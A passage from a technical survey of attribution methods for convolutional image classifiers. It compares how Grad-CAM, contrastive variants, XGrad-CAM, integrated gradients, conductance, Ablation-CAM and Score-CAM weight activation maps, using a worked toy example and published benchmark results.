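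Their argument concerns gradients with respect to pixels, but it also applies to activation maps. Adding 100a to every class score in the four-map example leaves the network's probabilities unchanged for every image, but it raises the weight of map a from 0.1 to 100.1, far above the weight of d. Multiplying each map by its weight does not help, because a's contribution to the heatmap rises from 1 to 1,001.

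Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different class-score gradients, so a map could look important in one network and unimportant in the other. They also argue that the probabilities are the network's intended output because the usual training loss is a function of them. The gradient of the correct class's probability captures a map's whole effect on that loss, unlike the gradient of one class score, which captures only part of it.

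The objection shows that class-score gradients can be arbitrary, but not that training typically makes them so. If it did, heatmaps based on these gradients would be hard to recognize, and they usually aren't. Srinivas and Fleuret, who raise this puzzle themselves, hypothesize that the class scores also work as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, so that the implicit model matched the data better, the gradients became more structured and explanatory. Worsening the match had the opposite effect. If they are right, a class-score gradient may show what makes a picture look like a dog without showing why the network classified it as a dog rather than a wolf.

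Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, but they make an exception for Grad-CAM because of vanishing gradients. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes the choice of score as still debated and relates the two options. Before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map computed from the probability is a probability-weighted sum of differences between the maps for the individual classes. In terms of the weights,

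weight of map k = p(c) · Σᵢ p(i) · (αₖ for class c − αₖ for class i)

When the network gives one class nearly all the probability, p(i) is close to zero for every other class, and all the weights shrink. With two classes whose scores before the softmax differ by 20, the lower-scoring class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The shrinking affects all maps by the same factor, however, so it doesn't change their order. Rescaling the heatmap would undo the shrinking if computers stored numbers exactly, but they round such tiny values, which causes errors. The probability and its logarithm should likewise produce the same Grad-CAM heatmap, since their gradients differ only by the factor p(c). Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between the two heatmaps in their example.

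### Contrastive weights

Contrastive methods keep Grad-CAM's procedure but take the gradient of a comparison between classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) poses the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is another class, and averages the gradients over each map to get its weight.

With many classes, one has to decide what to compare the target with. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, subtract a summary of all the rival scores from the target's score and differentiate the result. They try three summaries:

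- the mean of the rival scores
- the highest rival score
- a smooth compromise, log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(z) over the rivals

With the log-sum-exp version, the target's score minus the summary equals log(p / (1 − p)) up to a constant, where p is the target's probability. The gradient of this difference is the gradient of log p divided by 1 − p, and the division cancels the shrinking. Even when the network is very confident, the weights therefore have the same proportions as weights computed from the probability, which removes the main reason for treating Grad-CAM as an exception.

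Piland and colleagues compared the three versions with ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, after scaling every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. These are the mean squared differences:

| Summary of the rivals | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Highest | 0.0852 | 0.0858 | 0.0937 | 0.0307 |
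| Log-sum-exp | 0.0615 | 0.0656 | 0.0848 | 0.0059 |

A squared difference of 0.0852 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.29 per pixel, which is substantial on a scale from 0 to 1. Piland and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean over the 999 other classes, partly because the result matches Grad-CAM so closely on ordinary networks. That similarity is a reason to avoid the mean when trying to explain why "dog" scored higher than "wolf". Nearly all of the 999 classes are irrelevant to the picture, so subtracting their mean changes almost nothing. Comparing the target with its strongest rival does change the heatmap, but the change alone does not show that the explanation is better.

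Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, take a different approach. They find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and average the gradients of their scores. They then remove from the target's gradient everything that points in the same direction as this average:

g′ = g − (g·r / r·r) r

where g is the target's gradient, r the average gradient of the confused classes, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. What remains, g′, supplies the weights.

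To compare the methods, suppose the score in the four-map example is for "dog" and the only other class is "wolf", with a score of 0.18a + 4b + 10d. For the same image, the "wolf" score is 1.8 + 8 + 1 = 10.8, which is 2 points below the "dog" score.

| Map | Slope of the dog score | Slope of the wolf score | Difference | CASE weight | Points added to the dog's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.8 |
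| b | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.17 | −2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| d | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0.07 | −0.2 |

Grad-CAM shows a, b and d as evidence for "dog", although all three favour "wolf". Contrastive weights correct their signs, but still give c a weight of zero, even though "dog" wins only because of c. The contrastive heatmap would therefore be blank after the final ReLU. Saturation is a separate problem that contrastive weights do not solve.

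CASE gives d a small positive weight even though d favours "wolf". The formula subtracts only 0.79 times the slopes for "wolf", because it removes a shared direction rather than the rival's full effect. CASE can therefore identify a map as distinctive of a class when the map favours the rival.

Williamson and colleagues tested whether a method produces different heatmaps for different classes. For each correctly classified image, they made one heatmap for the network's top class and one for its second choice, and measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with DenseNet but failed with ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG, while CASE passed with all four.

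CASE unsurprisingly passes, because it removes what the classes share. A large overlap between Grad-CAM's heatmaps for two classes does not prove that its weights are wrong. The classes may be similar breeds of dog, with the evidence for both in the same place. Another result supports this reading. Grad-CAM failed both at DenseNet's last convolutional layer and at the normalization layer just before the final averaging. At the normalization layer, the network is close to the CAM case, where the weights are exact for the class score, so the heatmaps probably overlapped because both scores depended on the same regions.

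They also blanked out the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. A larger fall suggests that the heatmap highlighted pixels that mattered to the decision.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

None of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues argue that the regions that distinguish two classes need not be the ones whose removal reduces confidence most, especially when the classes share much evidence. That may be true, but the probability already depends on the rival classes, so this test should have suited a contrastive method better than one based on a single class score.

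## The view that sensitivity must be combined with activation

A gradient weight measures how much the class score changes per unit of a map's activation. The map's contribution also depends on how strongly it is activated, so people who take this view multiply the gradient by the activation. They disagree about what to do when the gradient changes with the activation, as it does for a saturated map.

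### Gradient × activation

The simplest version multiplies each slope by the activation at the same position and adds up the products over the map:

contribution of map k ≈ Σᵢⱼ (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) · Aᵏᵢⱼ

This is a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of removing the map. It assumes that the score changes linearly from its current value, with its current slope. Removing map k changes each of its values by −Aᵏᵢⱼ, so the estimated fall in the score is the sum above.

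In the four-map example, the estimates of 6 for b, 1 for a and 0.8 for d are correct because the score is linear in those maps. The estimate for the saturated map c is still 0.

Gradient × activation can also be too high. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(y − 1) and y is 1.1. The unit outputs 0.1, and it would output 0 if y were 0, so y contributes 0.1 relative to a baseline of zero. But the slope at y = 1.1 is 1, so gradient × activation is 1.1, eleven times the actual contribution. The error arises because extending that slope to y = 0 gives an output of −1, while the ReLU outputs 0.

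*How Important Is a Neuron?*, by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, describes both failures, saturation and overshoot, but its formulas appear to be misprinted, and the version published in 2019 has the same errors. The saturation example uses max(y, 1) at y = 2, where the slope is 1, but the function that saturates is min(y, 1). The overshoot example uses ReLU(y − 1) with an input just below 1, where the output and the slope are both zero, so gradient × activation is correct. The input has to be just above 1, say 1 + ε, so that the output is ε but gradient × activation is 1 + ε.

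### Biases and XGrad-CAM

In a ReLU network, both failures come from the biases in the later layers. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, prove that the class score of such a network equals

S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) · Aᵏᵢⱼ + Σᵤ (∂S/∂u) · bᵤ

where u runs over the units in the later layers and bᵤ is a unit's bias. In the four-map example, the first sum is 7.8. The cap on c comes from a ReLU with a bias of −1 and a weight of −5 to the score, so the second sum is (−1) × (−5) = 5. That accounts for the missing 5 points. In the overshoot example, the first sum is 1.1 and the bias accounts for −1.

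If the later layers had no biases, halving all the maps would halve the score. The gradients would stay the same as the maps shrank to zero, so gradient × activation would divide the whole score among the maps. The size of the bias terms therefore indicates how far the products are from adding up to the score.

Fu and colleagues use this result to derive XGrad-CAM, a heatmap method that tries to satisfy two axioms. The first, which they call sensitivity, concerns removal and has little to do with slopes. It requires each map's total in the heatmap to equal the drop in the score when that map is set to zero:

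S(all maps) − S(all maps except k) = Σᵢⱼ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ

The second, conservation, requires the whole heatmap to add up to the score:

S(all maps) = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ

No set of weights can always do both. If the score is the product of two maps, x·y, and both equal 1, removing either one costs the whole point. The first axiom then requires a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Fu and colleagues therefore look for the weights that violate the axioms least. After dropping two leftover terms that they can't control through the weights, they arrive at

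wₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ · (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

XGrad-CAM's weight is an average of the slopes that counts strongly active positions more, whereas Grad-CAM's is the plain average. For example, if a map has two positions with values of 9 and 1 and slopes of 2 and 6, Grad-CAM's weight is 4 and the map adds a total of 40 to the heatmap. XGrad-CAM's weight is 2.4 and the map adds 24, which equals 9 × 2 + 1 × 6. With XGrad-CAM, each map's total therefore equals the sum of gradient × activation over its positions. When a map has only one position, as in the four-map example, the two weights are identical, so map c still adds nothing to the heatmap.

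Dropping the leftover terms is safe only if they are small. Fu and colleagues measured them on 1,000 images at the last convolutional layers of five classifiers, and they were small on average in all five. This is almost guaranteed for Inception-V3 and ResNet-101, where little more than averaging and a linear layer follows. The results for AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 are more informative because these networks have several fully connected layers after the maps. Fu and colleagues state that large errors for individual maps, which an average could hide, usually occur in maps whose removal barely changes the score. Maps like c, with a large removal effect and no slope, therefore seem to be uncommon at that depth. In early layers, the leftover terms were large, so gradient × activation has much weaker support there.

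### Adding up slopes from a baseline

To give c its 5 points, one can add up slope × step as the map grows from zero to its actual value. The slope is 5 as c rises from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 3, so the sum is 5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. The slopes for a, b and d never change, so their contributions stay at 1, 6 and 0.8, and the four contributions add up to the full score of 12.8. The same procedure corrects the overshoot, because the slope of ReLU(y − 1) is 0 until y reaches 1, so only the last 0.1 of y's increase counts.

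Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the best-known form of this calculation, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They applied it to pixels, but it works for any layer. The contribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and t moves all the inputs together in a straight line from one to the other. The integral is the average slope along that line. A computer approximates it by calculating the gradient at a limited number of points, usually between 20 and 300. With ten equal steps, and the slope taken at the end of each, c gets 4.5 points. With a hundred steps it gets 4.95.

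Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Gradient × activation lacks this property. In the four-map example, its contributions total 7.8 instead of 12.8. Completeness is useful for detecting missing points, but it doesn't guarantee that the points are divided correctly among the maps, since a method that gave all 12.8 to map a would also be complete.

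The baseline matters too, because anything that equals its baseline gets a contribution of zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognizes a blackbird. With a black image as the baseline, the bird's black pixels get no credit, even if the network relied on them. Some researchers average the results over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a selection of training images.

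### Conductance and the choice of path

A straight line from zero to the actual maps passes through combinations of activations that no image may ever produce. Dhamdhere and colleagues let the image determine the path. They start from a black image, brighten it gradually until it becomes the actual picture, and follow each hidden unit as it changes. The unit's conductance is

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

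where y is the unit's activation and α goes from 0 for the black image to 1 for the full picture. At every small step, the method multiplies the slope of the score by the amount the unit has just changed. A map's conductance is the sum over its positions, and the conductances in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote conductance as a sum over pixels. This form shows where in the image a unit's contribution comes from, but it was slow to compute with the software of the time. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the pixel terms combine into the formula above, which needs only ordinary gradients.

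The choice of path affects the result whenever maps interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the total depends only on where the path starts and ends, but the individual shares depend on the path taken between those points. If the score is x·y and both rise from 0 to 1 together, each gets half a point. If x rises first, the score's slope in x stays zero because y is still 0, so x gets nothing and y gets the full point. The four-map example avoids this problem because each term in its score depends on only one map.

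Dhamdhere and colleagues defend their path with an argument about consistency. Suppose one unit computes x² from pixel x, another passes on pixel y unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the square root of the first by the second, giving x·y. Integrated gradients on the pixels divide the credit equally, so the two units should also get half each. A straight line through the units' values instead gives the first unit 1/3 and the second 2/3. (*How Important Is a Neuron?* gives 2/3 for the first unit, apparently because it omits a factor of one half, but the argument holds with either figure.) Conductance gives half to each because it follows the values the units take as the pixels change.

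The axioms narrow down the choice of method without settling it. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove, for functions on a bounded grid of values, that three axioms lead to path methods or mixtures of them. The contributions for a sum of functions must equal the sum of the contributions for each function, a unit that never affects the output must get zero, and the method must be complete. They acknowledge that these axioms don't determine which path to use. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the original claim that only certain path methods satisfy the axioms of integrated gradients is also false. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes higher demand never lowers the total cost, whereas more of a feature can lower a class score. Paths that double back therefore satisfy the axioms as well, and ruling them out takes an extra axiom. The choice of path, like the choice of baseline, is partly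 a decision about what "contribution" should mean.

### How well the measures predict removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four measures on an Inception network with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how much the score of the predicted class fell. They then repeated the process with the other measures. One of these, internal influence, averages the slope along the path but doesn't multiply it by the change in the unit. They ran a similar test on 100 texts with a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the average correlation between each measure and the drop in the score:

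| Measure | Images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation alone predicted almost nothing. Internal influence did better on images, but on reviews it tended to rank the filters in the wrong direction. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the mostly negative amounts it leaves out, which include the numbers that represent the words. In their example, a network turns an input of 1 into −1 and passes it through one more unit. Internal influence gives that unit a score of +1, while conductance gives it −1, which matches the output.

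Surprisingly, gradient × activation did better than conductance, even though gradient × activation ignores saturation. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact of the test. The test switches off one filter while the others stay on, which resembles computing a gradient with a large step, so they expected it to favour gradient × activation. They think the test can only show that activation and internal influence are worse than gradient × activation and conductance.

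This caveat is only partly convincing. Removing one filter while keeping everything else in place shows how much that filter adds to the score for this image, and gradient × activation best predicts the resulting drop. Conductance measures something slightly different, because it credits a filter for its contribution as the input changes from a black image to this one, when the other filters' activations are weaker too.

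The selection of filters may be a more serious problem. If "repeated the process" means that each measure was tested on its own top ten, the four correlations come from different sets of filters. A saturated filter like c has a gradient × activation of zero and would never be in that measure's top ten, so the test could not detect the failure that conductance is meant to fix.

A second experiment switched off filters until the network changed its prediction. When the filters were chosen by conductance, switching off an average of 3.7 was enough, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the top ten by internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. This shows that conductance finds filters that matter, but it doesn't show that the path integral was necessary, because there is no such figure for gradient × activation. The published version leaves the removal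 correlations out of its main text and relies on the axioms and a different test.

Shrikumar and colleagues removed many units at once, which should reduce the advantage for gradient × activation. They used a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units that differed most from their values for a black image and set them all back to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' predicted contributions. The output was the top class's score minus the average score of all classes. Here are the average errors, where lower is better:

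| Method | First layer | Second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Conductance took about forty times as long as the simple product and was no more accurate, and using 100 steps didn't help. DeepLIFT, introduced in the earlier paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network and needs no integral. Its default version was clearly better in the second layer, where an additional rule helps with cases that integrated gradients also handle badly. However, DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

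Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the tie between conductance and the simple product, and they still advise against the product because of saturation. Their caution is reasonable because the result comes from a single small network. But the tie suggests that the slopes in this network changed little along the path from the black image to the digit, and that most of the error had another source, probably interactions between the units.

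### Selecting filters for a class

The test that favours conductance asks which filters best identify a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. They used each measure to rank the filters on about 30 images per class, kept the top few, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives its accuracy on about 20 other images per class, in percent, over all four sets:

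| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance leads throughout, by 12 points with five filters and by about 3 with twenty. The published version repeats the test with a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a date. With five filters, conductance reached 86.6%, gradient × activation 73.2% and activation 54.2%. With twenty filters, all the measures scored between 91% and 94%, and activation was slightly ahead of gradient × activation.

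These differences are too large to dismiss, at least when only a few filters are allowed. But the test measures how well a filter indicates the class, averaged over many images. A filter can be an excellent indicator of "cheeseburger" even if it contributed little to the network's classification of a particular cheeseburger. The result therefore supports using conductance to choose filters for a class more than using it to measure a map's contribution to one decision.

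Together, the experiments strongly support multiplying the gradient by the activation. The evidence for summing gradients along a path is less clear, since this helped when selecting filters but not when predicting the effect of removal.

### Integrated Grad-CAM

In *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues compute a heatmap using a series of images that brighten from a black baseline to the original. At each brightness level, they multiply the gradients of the class score by the change in each activation map from the baseline, sum the results over the maps, and apply a ReLU. They then average over all brightness levels to get the final heatmap. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) describes this as averaging the Grad-CAM heatmaps of several copies of the image at different points between the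 baseline and the original.

The formula only partly corrects for saturation. It multiplies each slope by the total change since the baseline, while integrated gradients and conductance multiply it by only the change in the latest step. Slopes near the end of the path therefore count more than those near the start, and a saturated map's slope is zero near the end.

Suppose the maps in the four-map example grow in proportion to the brightness of the image. The term for c then has a slope of 5 only during the first third of the path, and its share is

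∫₀^(1/3) 5 · 3α dα ≈ 0.83

The shares of b, a and d are 3, 0.5 and 0.4, half of their contributions. Halving every share would be harmless, since the heatmap is rescaled for display. But even after doubling, c's share is 1.67 instead of 5, a third of the correct value. The maps are now in the correct order (b, c, a, d), but completeness fails.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies integrated gradients to the maps of a deep layer, along a straight line from a background value that is usually zero. This would give c its full 5 points. The paper is mainly about a different fault of Grad-CAM. When the slopes vary across a map, Grad-CAM can assign credit to a position that has no effect on the score.

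Sattarzadeh and colleagues compared their method with Grad-CAM on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. All figures are percentages:

| Test | VGG16, Grad-CAM | VGG16, Integrated | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap inside the object (higher is better) | 55.44 | 55.94 | 60.08 | 60.41 |
| Share of the brightest pixels inside the object (higher is better) | 51.7 | 55.6 | 60.25 | 61.94 |
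| Loss of confidence when the network sees only the brightest 15% of pixels (lower is better) | 49.47 | 47.96 | 35.80 | 34.49 |

The new method does better in every comparison, but most of the gains are small, and there are no error margins. It also took 54.8 milliseconds per image with 20 steps, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM. If saturation were a major problem at the last convolutional layer, even a partial repair should have produced a larger improvement. The small gains fit Fu and colleagues' finding that the bias terms are small at that depth, though a test of heatmaps could also miss large changes in the weights of individual maps.

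Some recent methods respond to unreliable gradients without integrating them. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) attribute incomplete heatmaps to saturation. They delete the weakest values from the Grad-CAM heatmap and merge the result with a heatmap made by masking the image. Deleting weak values can remove noise, but only the second heatmap can give weight to a saturated activation map.

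Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, reduce a map's weight when its slope seems to change quickly. Their factor is approximately

(1 + λ · Qₖ/Eₖ)⁻ᵖ

where Eₖ is the sum of the map's squared slopes and Qₖ measures curvature, the rate at which slopes change, multiplied by activation. The method sets λ and p separately for each image. The idea is sensible, because a straight-line estimate is poor where the function bends. But a ReLU network bends only at sharp corners. Its class scores have no curvature on either side of a corner, so the factor can't detect that c is past its cap or that y is just above its threshold. Sahar and colleagues work with the probability after softmax, and in a ReLU network all the curvature they measure comes from the softmax. They report results on ImageNet and a collection of flower photographs that match or exceed those of established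 methods, but that does not show that the factor corrects these two errors.

### Relevance and the early layers

Gradients are harder to use in layers further from the output. A path from an early layer passes through many ReLUs, and a slight change in the image can switch some of them on or off, so the gradient may differ sharply between two nearly identical images. Researchers call this the shattered gradient problem. It makes gradients noisy, and Eshghi and colleagues list noise in shallow layers among the weaknesses of gradient-based heatmaps.

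Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, argue that for this reason gradient-based heatmaps cannot explain intermediate layers. They weight the maps by relevance, which they compute by dividing the class score backward through the network, as Achtibat and colleagues did. They report better recognition and localization than other heatmap methods at every depth. Score-CAM avoids gradients by masking the image with each map in turn, but they say it is usually more than 500 times slower than their method.

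It isn't obvious why relevance should be less noisy than gradients. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reports that, in networks with ReLUs or similar activation functions, relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient × input. In that basic form, relevance would be as noisy as gradient × input, so any improvement would have to come from modified rules for dividing relevance.

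Such rules can make a large difference, as map c shows. It reaches the score through two ReLUs, one that adds 15 points and one that subtracts 10. The second ReLU receives 3 from c and −1 from its bias, for a total of 2. If the rule gives the bias its proportional share, c gets 3/2 of the −10, or −15. This cancels the 15 from the first ReLU and leaves c with 0, the same as gradient × activation. If the rule gives the bias nothing, c gets the whole −10 and ends up with 5, the correct contribution. Relevance therefore handles saturation in this example only under the second rule.

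A heatmap that weights each map by its relevance counts the activation twice, because relevance already includes it. In the four-map example, b has a relevance of 6 and an activation of 2, while a has a relevance of 1 and an activation of 10. They add 12 and 10 to the heatmap, so they look almost equally important even though b's relevance is six times a's. The heatmap also depends on the arbitrary scale of the maps again, a problem that gradient × activation had avoided.

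## The view that importance is what changes when a map is removed or isolated

Gradient × activation estimates how far the class score would fall without a given map. People who hold this view intervene and measure the class score instead of using gradients. Some remove one map, while others keep only the part of the image where one map is active.

### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, remove the maps one at a time. They run the image through the network to get the maps and the class score S. Then they set every value in map k to zero, leave the other maps alone, and run the later layers again. If the new score is Sₖ, the map's weight is

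rₖ = (S − Sₖ) / S

which is the fraction of the score lost. Once every map has a weight, they add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU, as in Grad-CAM. In the four-map example, where S is 12.8, the results are:

| Map | Gradient weight | Score without the map | Points lost | Ablation-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 11.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| b | 3 | 6.8 | 6 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 7.8 | 5 | 0.39 |
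| d | 8 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

*Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports Desai and Ramaswamy's claim that their method is immune to both saturation and "explosion", in which a filter with very little influence gets a high weight. Map c is an example of saturation and map d of explosion, and removal handles both correctly.

To test the heatmaps, Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the brightest part of each one, showed the network the matching pixels of the image, and measured how far its confidence in the class fell. These are some of the average falls on ImageNet, in percent, where lower is better:

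| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85 | 43.36 |
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.19 | 81.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01 | 31.70 |

The advantage almost disappears on ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy expected this, because ResNet-50 has no stack of fully connected layers after its last maps. With so little between those maps and the output, the gradient already predicts the effect of removing a map.

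### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, intervene on the image instead. For each activation map in the chosen layer, they take four steps:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image. In VGG16, this stretches 14 by 14 positions over 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Scale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. Multiply the image by the result, pixel by pixel. The image stays visible where the map is strong and fades out elsewhere.
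4. Run the whole network on the masked image and subtract the score of a baseline image from the class score. Call the result mₖ.

They then apply a softmax across the maps:

weight of map k = exp(mₖ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the original maps, followed by a ReLU.

Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so the baseline score cancels out. *Feature Activation Map* (2023) gives the unmasked image as the baseline, but a black image would produce exactly the same weights. Softmax also makes every weight positive, even for a map whose region lowers the class score. If the maps are never negative, the final ReLU therefore has no effect.

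It also matters whether the class score in step 4 is a probability or a logit. Wang and colleagues define the network's output as a probability, but they call it a logit in a comment in their algorithm. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. The heatmap would then be close to a plain sum of the maps, as in the activation view. With logits, a score 10 points higher makes a map's weight about 22,000 times larger, and a single map can determine the whole heatmap.

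### The charge of "false confidence"

Wang and colleagues reject gradients because of saturation, noise and what they call false confidence. They argue that a map with a higher gradient weight can contribute less to the output than a map with a lower one. Their figure shows an image masked with three activation maps whose gradient weights are 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map weighted 0.035 covers the animal's head, and it raises the class score least when only its region stays visible. They suggest that the cause may be vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients over the map. Later work repeats the claim as established fact. For example, *BroadCAM* (2023) lists false confidence and saturation as problems that Score-CAM avoids.

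The general claim is right, as map d shows, but the figure is poor evidence because it covers only three maps from one image. Wang and colleagues write that counterexamples are easy to find, but they don't count how often the order is wrong.

The figure also compares a slope per unit of activation with the effect of everything in a region. The highest of the three weights is only 1.7 times the lowest, so if the map with the lowest weight were twice as strong as the map with the highest, it would rank above it on weight × map. Grad-CAM's heatmap includes this multiplication, so the criticism applies more to ranking maps by weight alone, as Selvaraju and colleagues do when they name neurons, than to the heatmap.

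Most importantly, masking the image doesn't isolate a map, because the network recomputes all its maps from the masked image. The score therefore depends on whatever any filter detects in the visible region. Suppose maps a and b are active in the same part of the image, with the same shape. Their masks are identical after scaling, so Score-CAM gives them equal weights, even though a contributes 1 point and b contributes 6. A third map with that shape would get the same weight even if the later layers didn't use it.

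The size of the region can also affect the score. A map that covers the whole animal leaves more of the image visible than one that covers only the head, so its region may produce a higher score even if the head detector contributes more when the network processes the full image. Score-CAM measures how well the network recognizes the class from the region where a map is active. This is useful for finding the object, but it does not measure how much the map contributes.

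### Counting activation twice

Ablation-CAM avoids this confusion because it changes the map itself. Its weights measure well which maps contributed most, relative to a baseline of zero. But its heatmap multiplies each weight by the map and so counts activation twice, as Relevance-CAM does.

| Map | Share of the score | Weight × map | Share of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8% | 0.78 | 27% |
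| b | 47% | 0.94 | 32% |
| c | 39% | 1.17 | 40% |
| d | 6% | 0.01 | 0.2% |

Map c overtakes b, and the share of a more than triples, simply because a has high values.

The heatmap can even change when the network's function does not. The following derivation is not taken from a published paper, but it needs only the rescaling argument. Enlarge map k by a factor of s and shrink the next layer's weights to match. The score with map k set to zero stays the same, like every other score, so the weight rₖ doesn't change. But the map's part of the heatmap becomes

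rₖ · (sAᵏ) = s · rₖAᵏ

With s = 1,000, d's entry in the table rises from 0.00625 to 6.25, more than twice the other three entries combined. If the four maps are active in different parts of the image, the brightest spot moves from c's location to d's, even though d still contributes least. Grad-CAM's heatmap would stay the same.

Score-CAM's heatmap has this fault for a slightly different reason. Score-CAM scales each mask to run from 0 to 1, which removes the map's strength from the weight, so that strength isn't counted twice. But the final sum uses the original maps, which brings back their arbitrary scale. Adding up the scaled maps instead would solve this.

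For Ablation-CAM, the solution would be to divide the lost points by the map's own total:

(S − Sₖ) / Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Each map would then add exactly S − Sₖ to the heatmap, as the first axiom of Fu and colleagues requires, and rescaling a map would have no effect. *Feature Activation Map* and Feng and colleagues both instead give the Ablation-CAM weight as S − Sₖ divided by the class score S. Since S is the same for every map, this expresses the drop as a fraction of the score but does not correct for the size of the map.

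Dividing by S also gives weights the wrong sign when the class score is negative, which a logit can be. If the score for "cat" is −2 and removing a map lowers it to −3, the weight is (−2 + 3) / (−2) = −0.5. The map supports "cat" but gets a negative weight, and the heatmap shows the evidence against the class.

It is hard to tell how much the double counting matters in practice. In ResNet-50, as in any CAM network, removing one of the last maps lowers the class score by the map's class weight times its average. Ablation-CAM's weight is therefore Grad-CAM's weight multiplied by the map's average, up to a constant. The two sets of weights could be very different, yet their heatmaps scored within a point of each other in Desai and Ramaswamy's test. Perhaps the maps that matter in that layer have similar averages, or the test can't detect the difference.

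### What replaces a removed map

Removing a map means putting something in its place. Zero is the usual choice, but one could also use the map's average over many images, or its values for one other image. Suppose the maps have the following values in an average image and in some other picture:

| Map | This image | Average | Other picture | Points lost, zero | Points lost, average | Points lost, other picture |
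|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
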